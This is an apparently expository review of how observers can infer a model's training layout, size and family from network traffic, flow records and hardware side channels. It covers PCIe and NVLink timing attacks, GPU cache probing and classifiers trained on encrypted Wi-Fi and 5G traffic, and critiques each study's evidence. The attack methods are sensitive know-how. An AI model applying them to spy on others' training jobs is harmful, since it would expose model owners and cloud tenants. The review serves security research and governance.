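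The system first identifies which GPUs belong to the same job. It uses the flow records from a short period, such as one minute, and puts any two GPUs that exchange data in the same group, so if A communicates with B and B with C, all three are in one group.

This usually splits a job into several groups, because traffic inside a server doesn't pass through the switches. Suppose a job uses two servers with eight GPUs each, and each GPU communicates only with its counterpart in the other server. The flow records show eight separate pairs. The system uses the known location of each GPU to merge groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. This rule would wrongly merge two jobs that each used half the GPUs in the same servers.

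Jiang and colleagues tried this on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs and found 19 jobs, which they checked by hand with the teams running them.

Next, the system decides whether each pair of GPUs exchanges pipeline data or gradients. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs are all the same size, because every micro-batch has the same shape. Gradient exchanges usually produce transfers of several sizes. The system divides each pair's records into training steps and counts the different transfer sizes in each step. It labels the pair as pipeline if the most common count is one, and as data-parallel otherwise. Using the most common count makes the test less sensitive to lost packets and missing records.

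Some data-parallel pairs still look like pipeline pairs. The system corrects these misclassifications using the fact that GPUs holding the same part of the model form a closed group. If GPUs A and B exchange gradients, and so do B and C, then any traffic between A and C must also be data-parallel.

Jiang and colleagues tested the labels on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, whose true layouts they knew:

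| Length of recording | Correct before refinement | Correct after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96.00% | 100% |
| 3 minutes | 97.93% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 98.03% | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 99.61% | 100% |

The refinement works because the initial errors all mislabelled data-parallel pairs as pipeline pairs. If the system had labelled a single pipeline pair as data-parallel, it would have joined two separate groups and then relabelled all the pipeline pairs between them. Jiang and colleagues report that it never made this mistake in their tests, but they tested five jobs from internal teams, so we can't tell from their results how often it would happen with other customers' software.

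An observer can also use the labels to work out how the job is divided among its GPUs. If a 1,024-GPU job has gradient groups of 16 GPUs and pipelines of eight stages, then 1,024 / (16 × 8) = 8 GPUs must share each stage through tensor parallelism, even though that traffic never passes through the switches.

The system finds training steps from the gaps between gradient transfers, which are much longer between steps than within one. For each point in the sequence, it calculates the probability that the pattern of gaps has just changed, and marks a boundary when this exceeds 95%. Each step ends with a burst of gradient traffic, so the end of the burst marks the end of the step. The system then places the pipeline and gradient transfers on a timeline for each GPU and treats the time between them as calculation.

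On one job with 1,024 GPUs, the timeline matched measurements from a profiler inside the training software to within 0.3%. Jiang and colleagues don't define this error precisely or report the same test for any other job.

None of these results measures the model's layers. The flow records include the size of each transfer, so an operator could try to add up the gradients as described above, but Jiang and colleagues use the sizes only to distinguish the two kinds of pair.

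### Inferring the layout from one reading a second

*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) infers a job's layout from even less information. The system runs on Alibaba Cloud, which has more than 40,000 GPUs for this kind of training, and checks for network failures by sending small test messages between network cards. Testing every pair of cards would take too long, so the system estimates which pairs the job uses, based only on each card's average throughput, measured once a second.

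GPUs that hold the same part of different copies do the same work, so their cards should be busy and idle in the same pattern. The system converts each card's readings into a record of which frequencies are present and how they change over time, then groups cards with similar records. It also applies three constraints:

- The groups should be as close to equal in size as possible.
- The group size must divide the number of cards in the job.
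- No group may contain two cards from the same server.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a job with 512 GPUs, each with its own network card. If the system finds groups of eight, there are eight copies of the model, and each copy spans 512 / 8 = 64 GPUs. Earlier pipeline stages have their bursts before later ones, so the delays between bursts show which stage each group belongs to. If there are eight stages, the remaining factor of eight is tensor parallelism.

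The rule about servers seems to depend on each server holding parts of only one copy. In ordinary data parallelism, each of the eight GPUs in a server may hold a complete copy and behave identically, but the rule would still put them into eight different groups. The system would then infer that each copy spans at least eight GPUs. This error would matter little for finding network failures, but it would mislead someone estimating the model's size.

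Liu and colleagues don't report how often the inferred layout is correct, but they do report that the system detected network failures with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall, and located them with 95.7% accuracy. These figures are only indirect evidence about the layout, because the system can make mistakes in the layout and still detect failures. If it wrongly includes a pair of cards, it sends an unnecessary test message, and if it omits a pair, other messages may still cross the faulty equipment. For jobs with 2,048 cards, the system reduced the number of tests per round from about 60,000 to 2,600, but this doesn't show whether it chose the right pairs.

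The researchers acknowledge that the inference may be wrong when customers are debugging or using a new form of parallelism. They expect the method to work for mixture-of-experts models too, but don't report a separate test on them.

One reading per second is enough to show the training steps on this platform, which typically last about 30 seconds, but not cycles shorter than two seconds. A network card running at 400 gigabits per second could transfer a Llama 3 8B block in about 9 milliseconds, so a single reading could contain every block in the model. The readings also understate the peaks of short bursts. In one example the peaks reach only 15 gigabits per second, although Liu and colleagues say the true peaks were close to the card's maximum speed.

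Both systems rely on information that normally only an operator has. The Platform-X system needs flow records from across the network and a map of which GPU is in which server. The Alibaba Cloud system needs readings from every card in a job, with those cards already identified.

### From a layout to the size of a model

A layout constrains the architecture only loosely. A pipeline with eight stages normally needs at least eight layers. The number of GPUs per copy of the model also limits how many parameters can fit in memory. Suppose each copy spans 64 GPUs with 80 GB each, or 5.12 TB in total. Avesani and colleagues estimate that training often needs 4 to 10 times as much memory as the parameters alone. At two bytes per parameter, the model could have at most 640 billion parameters at the lower estimate, or 256 billion at the higher one. The number could be far smaller, because developers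 also spread models over more GPUs to train them faster. It could be somewhat larger if the copies divide some of the data structures used in training among themselves.

The duration of a step also constrains the product of the number of parameters and the number of tokens per step. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If 1,024 GPUs each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and a step takes 10 seconds, this product is about 6.8 × 10¹⁷. That would fit a model with 171 billion parameters and 4 million tokens per step, or one with 85 billion parameters and 8 million tokens. An observer who had worked out the batch size from pipeline transfers could choose between them if they also knew how efficiently the GPUs were running.

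### How much repetition helps

*Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), a study of how to arrange optical links between GPUs, reports that traffic from language-model training repeats even in detail, whereas ordinary cloud traffic is predictable overall but random in detail.

*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (Long, Gao et al., 2026) measured this repetition in a recording of an 18-billion-parameter GPT model training on 256 GPUs. Several transfers competed for the same links on 65,870 occasions, but these involved only 1,488 distinct combinations of transfers and links. Transfer rates were steady 98.82% of the time. Steady rates help an observer who can time a burst but can't count its bytes, because its duration is then nearly proportional to its size.

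Each link also carries nearly the same amount of data at every step, and *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this regularity to detect faulty equipment. In simulations of a network with 32 lower and 16 upper switches, the method could detect faults that affected as little as 1% of a link's traffic.

Their network also shows how repeated measurements can all be wrong in the same way. It spreads the packets of each transfer across all 16 upper switches, so a link from one of them carries a sixteenth of the transfer. If one of the other 15 switches loses its connection to the sender or receiver, that share rises to a fifteenth. An observer who didn't know about the failure would overestimate the transfer by 6.7% at every step.

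### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models produce less regular traffic, but it could reveal more about their layers. In these models, some or all blocks have several feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. When the experts are on different GPUs, as they often are, each such layer needs one exchange to send tokens to their experts and another to bring the results back, and the backward pass needs two more.

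Where these exchanges cross the network, an observer could count them and divide by four to get the number of mixture-of-experts layers. Mixtral 8x7B has 32 such layers, so eight equal pipeline stages would have four each, and each GPU would take part in 16 exchanges per micro-batch. A similar model without experts would send no traffic between the layers within a stage.

The sizes could also reveal how many experts process each token. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each of p GPUs sends

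K × (p − 1)/p × M

bytes in each exchange, where K is the number of experts per token and M is the size of the activations on that GPU. The pipeline transfers give M directly. For Mixtral, M is 33.6 MB, so with experts spread over eight GPUs and K = 2, each GPU would send 58.7 MB. An observer who measured both sizes and knew p could solve for K. Nobody appears to have tried this on recorded traffic.

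In practice, routers don't spread tokens evenly. *RailWave* (2026), which proposes a way to balance traffic between GPUs, points out that the amount each GPU sends and receives depends on the text. The observer would have to average over many exchanges, and a router that consistently preferred certain experts would bias the average. Traffic on one network card may also be a poor guide to how busy the experts are. In 900 measurements, each covering one layer in one training step, *RailWave* found that imbalance between experts explained little of the imbalance between groups of network cards.

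Some software makes the sizes fixed again. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes an option in Nvidia's training library that pads every expert's input to the same maximum. If the software also sent the padding over the network, the observer would see stable sizes that reflected the maximum the developer chose rather than the number of tokens each expert received.

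The unevenness might be a clue to the architecture. *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations* (2026) compares routing in five open models that combine information between tokens in different ways. On real text, a model with standard attention and one with Mamba-2, an alternative to attention, used their experts almost evenly. Two models with other designs kept sending many tokens to the same experts, and the fifth was in between. Spreading the experts over more GPUs hardly changed this. But the study measured routing inside the models, not network traffic, and with only five models it is hard to tell whether the attention design caused the differences.

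## Can traffic identify the type of model without measuring its layers?

Researchers have trained programs that identify a model's type from its traffic with 90% to 100% accuracy, but for at most a few dozen models. Their experiments don't establish that the programs recognised the type itself, because in the two studies that describe their data, each type of model was trained on a different kind of data. The models probably also differed greatly in size, so a program that used only message size might have scored nearly as well.

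The types are broad families. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) consist mainly of the convolutional layers described earlier. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary from each item to the next. Some studies include transformers as a third family.

To identify a model's family, an observer records traffic from many training jobs whose families are known and uses it to train a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels. The observer then runs the classifier on traffic from an unknown job. Unlike layer-by-layer recovery, this doesn't require finding the boundaries between layers or knowing how the training software formats its messages. The classifier outputs only a family label, such as "CNN", without the number of layers or their sizes.

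### What the classifier uses

The method comes from earlier work that identified which websites people visited from their encrypted traffic. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, explain that encryption often leaves enough of a traffic pattern visible for classification. The classifier usually works from summary numbers called features, which for training traffic include:

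- the average, spread and extremes of packet sizes
- the share of packets travelling in each direction
- the average gap between packets and how much the gaps vary
- the number, length and regularity of bursts.

The studies of model families all use federated learning, where the devices that train the model are called clients. In each round, the server sends the current model to every client, and each client trains it on its own data and sends back an update. An observer sees a burst of downloads, a quiet period while the clients train, and a burst of uploads. Like a gradient, each upload has one value per parameter. The length of the quiet period depends on the model, the device and how much data the client processes before replying.

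### Thirty-nine recordings on one computer

In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain ran the server and all the clients on one PC and recorded the messages between them. They trained CNNs of various designs to classify small images and RNNs to forecast sunspot activity. They varied the training settings, including the number of passes each client made over its data before sending an update. In some runs, they browsed the web to add unrelated traffic.

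Three classifiers were trained on 16 recordings, eight from each family, and tested on another 23. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, labelled all 23 correctly. The other two, a support vector machine and a gradient-boosted classifier, each made one mistake, for an accuracy of 95.7%.

This test is too small to rank the classifiers. Even the perfect score is weak evidence, because a classifier right 88% of the time would get all 23 recordings right about once in 20 attempts. Shuvo and Hossain acknowledge that their small dataset probably caused the classifiers to overfit, or learn quirks of these particular recordings.

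The gaps between packets distinguished CNNs from RNNs better than packet sizes did. But every CNN was trained on images and every RNN on sunspot data, so the gaps may have reflected the task rather than the architecture. If a client finished a pass over the sunspot series sooner than a pass over tens of thousands of images, the classifier could have learned to recognise short rounds. The gaps also depended on how the simulated clients shared one computer, and their messages never crossed a real network.

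### Encrypted Wi-Fi traffic

The same group then tried a real wireless network in *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025). The three clients were a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook, each with different hardware and a different operating system. The observer recorded encrypted traffic at the Wi-Fi access point for 250 to 300 seconds at a time, starting at any point in training.

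The CNNs included ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, and the RNNs included several versions of LSTM and GRU, two common recurrent designs. A plot in *FLARE* names eight models, four from each family. The CNNs were trained on five image datasets, and the RNNs on phone sensor readings, heart recordings and sunspot data.

The system uses one random forest for statistics about the whole recording and another for finer details of packet sizes. A third classifier combines their outputs. The following table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For CNNs, precision is the share of "CNN" labels that were correct, and recall is the share of CNN recordings that the system labeled as CNNs. A perfect score is 1.

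| Features | CNN, known models | RNN, known models | CNN test, unseen models | RNN test, unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.800 | 0.893 |
| Packet details | 0.894 | 0.766 | 0.587 | 0.718 |
| Both | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.914 | 0.880 |

These scores come from a version that combines the outputs with logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. Using both kinds of features did not always help on unseen models, although Shuvo and colleagues call the advantage consistent. When they used gradient boosting instead, the whole-recording features alone scored 0.929 for CNNs and 0.917 for RNNs, better than the 0.909 and 0.879 for both kinds together.

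The tests on unseen models were probably very small. Over five rounds of testing, the system found 80% of the RNN recordings on average, with a standard deviation of 16.3 percentage points. Three RNN recordings per round would give exactly these figures if the system found all three in two rounds and two of the three in each of the other rounds. The researchers don't report the number of recordings or say which models they withheld.

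Differences between devices could also limit the method. By one standard measure, the average gap between packets separated CNNs from RNNs about nine times as strongly on the Nvidia computer as on the MacBook. Shuvo and colleagues don't report testing the method on a device left out of the training recordings.

An attacker with different recording equipment might also record different packet sizes from the same traffic. Some "packets" in the published examples are about 60,000 bytes long, 40 times the size of an ordinary packet. Network cards and their software often merge packets before a capture program records them, and Pekár and colleagues list effects of this kind among common measurement problems.

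*Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (2026), a survey, cites the scores of 0.992 and 0.980 as evidence that architectures leave stable signatures despite differences in devices and data. But these are the scores for known models, and no CNN in the experiment was trained on the same data as an RNN.

Shuvo and colleagues also tested whether knowing the family would help an attacker disrupt training. They restricted one client's connection to a third of the speed that a job of that family needs. This delayed a CNN job by 109%, compared with 0.1% when the attacker mistook it for an RNN. However, an attacker who can record the traffic could measure the connection speed without identifying the family.

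### 5G scheduling signals

*FLINT*, by Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, describes an observer who can't record packets but uses a radio receiver to collect the unencrypted scheduling records that a 5G base station broadcasts. These records specify when each device should send or receive and how many bytes. Each device has a temporary identifier that changes when it reconnects, so the researchers wrote an algorithm to link each device's identifiers. In a recording of about ten minutes, the algorithm correctly assigned eight identifiers to three devices.

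The researchers tested the system on their own 5G network with three clients, each training a CNN, an RNN or a transformer. They don't name the datasets or say how many models they used from each family. The system fills in records that the receiver probably missed, then uses three classifiers to examine activity at different time scales, the regularity of the rounds and the changes from one round to the next. A fourth combines their results.

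With five-minute recordings, the system averaged an F1 score of 0.930 across the three families. It scored 0.978 for RNNs, 0.918 for transformers and 0.895 for CNNs, and most of its errors confused CNNs with transformers. Simple statistics like those in the Wi-Fi study scored 0.834 on the same signals and 0.877 after the software filled in missing records, so much of the improvement came from repairing the recordings.

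The published percentages are consistent with a test of 155 recordings per family, far more than in the first study, but the recordings may not have been independent. The researchers cut each client's traffic into five-minute windows and used cross-validation, holding back a fifth of the windows at a time. They don't mention keeping windows from the same training session together. If they didn't, the classifier could have recognised a session it had trained on, with the same model, data, device and radio conditions. Pekár and colleagues stress the need to split data to prevent this kind of leakage.

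The system also had trouble with unfamiliar traffic. The researchers set a confidence threshold that kept about 90% of recordings from the known models, then tested it on a mixed "other" category, which they describe as unseen model variants or background traffic. The system rejected only 11.1% of these recordings and assigned the rest to one of the three families. Some of those labels might have been right, since a recording could have come from an unfamiliar CNN. But an attacker monitoring a public 5G cell would also receive signals from many phones that weren't training anything, and this system might label most of those signals as training jobs.

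### Telling training from other work

Traffic may also show whether a device is training a model at all. In *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues used a classifier to distinguish federated learning from inference (using a trained model). It was 100% accurate in a setup with one small Nvidia computer as the server and two as clients.

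A second classifier divided each federated round into four phases: downloading the model, training, uploading the update and evaluating the model. It was 95.9% accurate overall and almost perfect at recognising training and uploads. Most of its mistakes came from confusing downloads with evaluation, which the researchers attribute to similar transfer sizes and timing.

Oyaniyi and colleagues say the perfect score reflects a natural difference between learning and inference rather than an artefact of the laboratory. Their experiment can't show this, because they used different models and data for the two activities. For learning, they trained a ResNet-18 on small pictures and an LSTM on phone sensor readings. For inference, they used YOLO, a model that finds objects in larger photographs. The classifier could have reached 100% by recognising YOLO's traffic. The comparison of phases is less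 affected, because the same models went through all four phases.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses physical signals instead of network traffic, but avoids this problem. The researchers recorded the same 17 models during inference and three kinds of training, with 170 recordings of each activity, so a difference in model size couldn't explain a difference between activities. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which uses readings from the computer's hardware, has a larger dataset of more than 1,400 labelled records covering over 100 hours.

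### Would the size of the update explain the results?

Update size could explain much of the success in telling CNNs from RNNs. Shuvo and colleagues give it as one of their main reasons for expecting the families to produce different traffic. A ResNet18 that sorts pictures into ten categories has about 11.2 million parameters, so its update is about 45 MB at four bytes per value. An LSTM layer with n inputs and h units has roughly

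4h × (n + h + 1)

parameters. With nine sensor readings as inputs and 128 units, that is about 71,000 parameters, or 0.28 MB, less than a hundredth of the size of the ResNet18 update. The researchers don't report the sizes of their RNNs. But if most were this small, a rule that labelled every update above a few megabytes as a CNN would have worked very well.

None of the three studies of model families reports how well such a rule would work. The rule would have to use the total bytes sent in each round, because using average speed may lead to the opposite answer. In the Wi-Fi experiment, RNN jobs needed 384 megabits per second on average and CNN jobs needed 216, although the CNN figure varied widely.

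The 5G study includes a partial check. As a possible defence, the researchers compressed each update where possible and padded it to a fixed size, then ran the classifier again:

| Padded size | CNN recordings identified | RNN recordings identified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 0% | 100% |
| 10 MB | 85.2% | 100% |

At 10 MB, the system distinguished most CNNs from RNNs even though their updates were the same size, so it can't have relied on update size alone. The failure at 5 MB suggests that size mattered for CNNs, but this is less certain. The percentages are consistent with a test of only nine CNN recordings at 5 MB and 54 at 10 MB. The two groups may also have contained different models, since a large CNN wouldn't fit into 5 MB.

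When the sizes are equal, the classifier still has the timing, which depends on more than the model's family. The quiet period in each round lasts roughly as long as

examples × passes over the data × time per example.

Only the time per example depends directly on the architecture, and it also depends on the device and the size of each example. In another part of the 5G study, an undisturbed round took 44 seconds on average for a CNN client and 26 seconds for an RNN client. A five-minute recording would contain about seven CNN rounds or eleven RNN rounds, so a classifier could tell the two apart by counting rounds. If the RNN's developer doubled the number of passes over the data in each round, the count would fall and the same classifier might misclassify the RNN as a CNN.

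An attacker might not care why the classifier works. If most CNNs in use are large and process images, while most RNNs are small and process sensor data, an attacker could usually identify the family from size alone. Shuvo and colleagues argue that identifying the family also reveals what kind of data the clients hold. Knowing that a model is a transformer reveals less about the data, because developers use transformers for text, images and sensor readings.

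### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could separate these explanations by training every family on the same data and at the same sizes. An RNN can read a 28 × 28 pixel image as a sequence of 28 rows, and a CNN can slide its filters along a sensor recording. An LSTM with about 1,660 units that reads 28 pixels at a time has about 11.2 million parameters, the same as the ResNet18. Each client would also process the same number of examples before sending an update.

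The researchers would then test the classifier on training sessions, models, datasets and devices that were missing from its training data. They would compare it with two simple rules, one using only the bytes per round and the other only the length of the round. With matched models, the bytes rule should do no better than guessing. If the classifier beat both rules, the model family would have to affect the traffic in some other way. Otherwise, the classifier would only be measuring size and speed, which an observer can do directly.

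### Why federated traffic hides the layers

Even a reliable classifier wouldn't reveal the individual layers, and federated learning makes them harder to measure than ordinary data parallelism does. A federated client finishes training before it sends anything, so it doesn't pause between layers to compute the next one. Layer boundaries might still be visible if the software sent each tensor as a separate message, but if it packs the whole update into one message, the observer sees only the total size.

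Federated clients also send updates much less often than workers in ordinary data-parallel training. If three clients split the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 equally, and each makes five passes over its share in batches of 32, each client takes about 2,600 training steps between uploads. Data-parallel workers could exchange gradients at every step, giving the observer far more measurements to compare.

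An upload's total size can still reveal more about the model than the classifier's label. In the Wi-Fi study, the features separated the two families but didn't clearly separate individual models such as ResNet and DenseNet. With ten output categories, an update is about 45 MB for ResNet18 and about 28 MB for the common 121-layer DenseNet. If the clients sent uncompressed four-byte values, an observer could tell these two models apart by adding up the bytes in a single upload.

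## Who can observe the traffic, and what if they cannot capture packets?

The network's operator has the best view, because all traffic between servers passes through the switches. Other observers may get only summaries of the traffic, or may notice only that it slows down their own programs. How much of the architecture they can infer depends on how much detail they have:

| What the observer records | What it shows | What the observer can infer |
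|---|---|---|
| Packets with readable headers | Length, time, endpoints and connection of each packet | Tensor sizes if the software sends tensors separately, otherwise bucket sizes at best |
| Packets in an encrypted tunnel | Length and time of each packet, but only the tunnel's endpoints | The same if one job has the tunnel to itself, otherwise mostly totals |
| Flow records | Bytes, time and endpoints of each transfer | Layout of the job, length of a step, perhaps the number of parameters |
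| Bytes per second on each network card | How busy each card is | Length of a step, rough layout, perhaps the total gradient size |
| Delays on shared hardware | When another program is busy | Which of a few known models is training |

### The network operator

A switch can copy the packets passing through one port to another port, where a recorder stores them. Operators use this feature, called port mirroring, to diagnose faults. To infer an architecture, they need only the start of each packet, where the header gives the packet's length. A network card running at 400 gigabits per second sends 50 GB per second. Keeping only the first 128 bytes of each 4,096-byte packet reduces this to about 1.6 GB per second.

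Many operators keep only flow records, which were enough for the system on Platform-X to reconstruct the layout of jobs. Some switches build these records from a sample of the packets, which makes the byte counts less accurate. Suppose a switch samples one packet in 1,000. VGG-16's largest bucket, at 411 MB, fills about 100,000 packets of 4,096 bytes, so the switch would sample about 100 of them and the estimated size would typically be off by 10%. Averaging over 100 training steps would reduce the error to about 1%, which is accurate enough to compare the bucket with those of published models, but not to factor its size into layer dimensions.

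### A program on one of the workers

In ordinary data parallelism, each worker already holds the whole model, so it doesn't need to infer it. In pipeline parallelism, a worker holds only its own layers. It could calculate the model's width from the activations it receives, because it knows how many tokens each transfer covers, but it wouldn't see the gradients of other stages.

Someone who runs an unrelated program on a worker might try to record its packets. This usually requires administrator rights, and on large clusters it may miss the gradients. Capture programs normally get copies of packets from the operating system, but many clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the sending machine's network card reads data from that machine's memory and the receiving machine's card writes it into memory there. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents a design for programmable network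 cards, explains that these transfers bypass the operating system and the main processor. An ordinary capture program would therefore see the job's setup messages, if those use the normal network software, but not the gradients.

RDMA traffic is fully visible to a recorder attached to a switch. RDMA can make the observer's work easier, because the first packet of a write gives the length of the whole write. RoCE v2, which runs RDMA over Ethernet, has no built-in encryption, so the headers and contents are readable unless the operator adds encryption.

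A program on the worker that cannot capture packets may still be able to read hardware counters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses nine Nvidia GPU readings, taken once a second, to check whether a GPU is training a model. They include power, temperature and the amount of data moving between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Sampling once a second is far too slow to separate layers.

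### What encryption hides

Encryption leaves the size and timing of messages largely intact. Some information must also stay readable so that the network can deliver the packets. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) lists addresses, packet lengths and timestamps among the details that encryption protocols can't hide.

How much else an observer can see depends on where the encryption happens. If the training software encrypts its own messages, the observer can still read the headers that identify each connection and number its bytes. IPsec encrypts the contents of each internet packet, including those headers. *NeVerMore* (2022), a study of attacks on RDMA storage systems, notes that administrators can apply IPsec to RDMA without changing any applications, and that all connections between the same two addresses share one security policy. An observer would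 then see a single stream between two machines, without the byte numbers that help to identify retransmissions, and might be unable to separate the gradients from other data.

A tunnel between two gateways hides even the addresses of the individual machines. If several jobs share the tunnel, the observer has to separate them by timing, which may be impossible when their bursts overlap.

Link-layer encryption hides everything sent over a cable except the hardware addresses of the devices at its ends. Someone tapping the cable sees little more than the lengths and times of the packets. But each switch decrypts the packets to forward them, so the network operator sees as much as it would without encryption.

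These methods add some bytes to each packet, but an observer can subtract them. The 294,912-byte tensor in the earlier example needs 202 packets. If encryption adds 32 bytes to each, the total grows by 6,464 bytes, or 2.2%. The small packets that Dai and colleagues used to separate tensors would still be small. Hiding the sizes would require padding or sending data at a constant rate.

Someone with a nearby radio receiver also relies on information that encryption leaves visible, as in the Wi-Fi and 5G experiments on federated learning. A receiver is of little use for observing training traffic in a data centre, because that traffic travels through cables. GPUs do emit radio waves, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* cites a 2026 conference paper on inferring architectures from these emissions at long range, but that method measures computation rather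 than network traffic.

### Sensing delays through a shared connection

An observer who can't record the victim's packets may still notice when the victim is using shared hardware, because the observer's own requests take longer. Tan, Wan and colleagues tested this in *Invisible Probe* on a server whose GPU and RDMA network card shared a PCIe switch. PCIe is the standard connection between a computer's processor and its other components, and a PCIe switch lets several components share one link to the processor.

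The attacker's computer repeatedly requested four bytes of memory from the server's network card, waiting for each reply before sending the next request. The server's card had to fetch the bytes through the shared switch. A request took about 1.3 microseconds when the link was idle and 9.6 microseconds when the processor was exchanging a large array with the GPU. The attacker's network card timed the replies with its own clock, which is more precise than software timing.

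The researchers trained ten known models, from logistic regression to the image model Inception-v3, and collected 1,000 sequences of delays. They trained a classifier on 85% of the sequences, and it identified the model correctly in all of the remaining 150 or so. However, the models required very different amounts of calculation and each ran for the same number of training steps, so the length of the run might have been enough to tell many of them apart.

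Tan and colleagues also tried to identify individual layers, without success. They recorded the delays from one model with a convolutional layer, another with an activation function and a pooling layer, and a third with all of these. The third recording did not look like the first followed by the second, because the traffic from different layers overlapped.

Even a successful separation might not have revealed the layers' sizes. The models were trained on a single GPU, so the delays came from data moving between the processor and the GPU, not from gradients exchanged with other machines. In a cluster, gradients often pass through a network card on the same PCIe switch as the GPU, where a probe might sense them, but the researchers didn't test this.

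The attack also requires an unusual arrangement in which the server lets the attacker read some of its memory by RDMA, through a card that shares a PCIe switch with the victim's GPU. The researchers assumed the attacker knew how the components were connected. They couldn't find a public cloud that met the conditions for attacking a GPU, so their cloud test used a storage drive instead and identified web pages, not models.

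### Sensing traffic between GPUs

In *NVBleed*, Yicheng Zhang and colleagues attacked links that do carry gradients. The victim's program ran on two, four or eight GPUs in one server, joined by Nvidia's NVLink. The attacker's program ran on another GPU that shared one of these links. It repeatedly copied 256 bytes across the link and timed each copy. Even a four-byte transfer by another program could delay a copy by more than 10%.

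The attacker could sometimes also read Nvidia's performance counters, which count the bytes received over each link, including those in other users' traffic. Since 2019, administrators have been able to block ordinary users from reading these counters.

The researchers recorded 18 programs 50 times each. Eight were molecular simulations, and ten were models ranging from a simple regression to VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They tested three classifiers on a fifth of the recordings, or ten per program. The table gives the best F1 score in each setting, where random guessing would score about 0.06:

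| GPUs used by the victim | P100 server, timing only | P100 server, timing and counters | V100 server, timing only | V100 server, timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.827 | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.978 |
| 4 | 0.880 | 0.954 | 0.892 | 0.886 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.909 | 0.734 | 0.854 |

The counters helped in every setting except the V100 server with four GPUs, where the small drop corresponds to about one recording out of 180.

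All ten models trained on the same handwritten digits, so the type of data can't explain the results, though it might in the federated-learning studies. But the models differed greatly in size, and the researchers enlarged the images for the five biggest. As in the PCIe experiment, the classifier could choose only among programs it had been trained on.

The researchers left recovering layer settings to future work. The counters look promising for this because they report bytes, but reading them is slow. When the researchers used the counters to pass hidden messages between two programs, they sent at most about 1,880 bits a second, with one reading per bit. At that rate, a 25 GB/s link could carry 13 MB between readings, which is more than the gradient of any convolutional layer in VGG-16.

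In another test, the attacker and the victim used separate virtual machines, each with its own GPUs. Their transfers couldn't slow each other down, so the attack worked only if the attacker could read the counters. The researchers point out that a cloud customer can often install an older driver that allows this. They identified which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 0.886, but didn't try to identify models in training. They also set up both virtual machines inside one rented machine instead of finding a stranger's virtual machine to attack.

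Both servers used old GPUs connected directly to each other. The researchers didn't test newer servers, which connect GPUs through a switch. Newer GPUs can also encrypt this traffic. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 leaves NVLink unprotected in its confidential mode, while the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption of both NVLink traffic and copies over PCIe. Encryption probably wouldn't remove the delays, because encrypted data still occupy the link.

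### Other shared hardware

One experiment came closer to measuring a layer. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, monitored the cache of another GPU, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Their program filled parts of the cache with its own data, then checked how often the victim's program had pushed them out. The victim trained a model with one hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output:

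| Units in the hidden layer | Average number of cache misses |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

Larger layers caused more misses, so an attacker who had measured these four versions in advance could tell them apart. But making the layer eight times larger less than doubled the number of misses, so an attacker couldn't calculate an unfamiliar layer's size directly from the count. With several layers, the attacker would also have to work out which layer caused which misses. Dutta and colleagues describe the attack as preliminary.

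GPUs can affect each other even without a direct link. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that a program on one GPU can estimate the length of a language model's answers on another GPU that shares the same main memory. The estimates had a 0.99 correlation with the actual lengths, and the program could also often detect when the model refused a request. Neither result reveals the model's architecture. Giving the two users separate memory controllers removed nearly all of the signal.

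Network cards are another possible target. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes how one cloud customer can overload an RDMA card and slow down others who share it. The study is about disruption, but the slowdown shows that customers sharing a card aren't fully isolated from one another. A customer might be able to detect another's training steps from such delays. Recovering layers would be much harder, because a delay shows that the card is busy but not how many bytes it is sending for a particular tensor.

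### How realistic is this on a dedicated cluster?

Attacks that rely on shared hardware don't apply when one company has the whole cluster to itself, unless an attacker can run a program on it. They are a greater risk for customers who rent a few GPUs in a shared server. Those customers' jobs may fit inside the server, in which case recording network traffic wouldn't capture their gradients.

A company that rents a dedicated cluster still has to trust the cloud operator, who normally controls the switches and can record the traffic. If the company owns the cluster, the observer would have to be an employee or an intruder. Someone who can log in to the servers might copy the model's code, which describes the architecture exactly, so traffic is more useful to a person who can manage the network but not log in.

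Training across several sites gives outsiders another opportunity to observe the traffic, because the gradients travel over long-distance cables that another company may own. Link encryption would hide the contents and most of the headers, but someone tapping the cable could still measure the bursts. Converting the bytes into a parameter count would require knowing how the sites combine their gradients.

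### Network taps for checking international agreements

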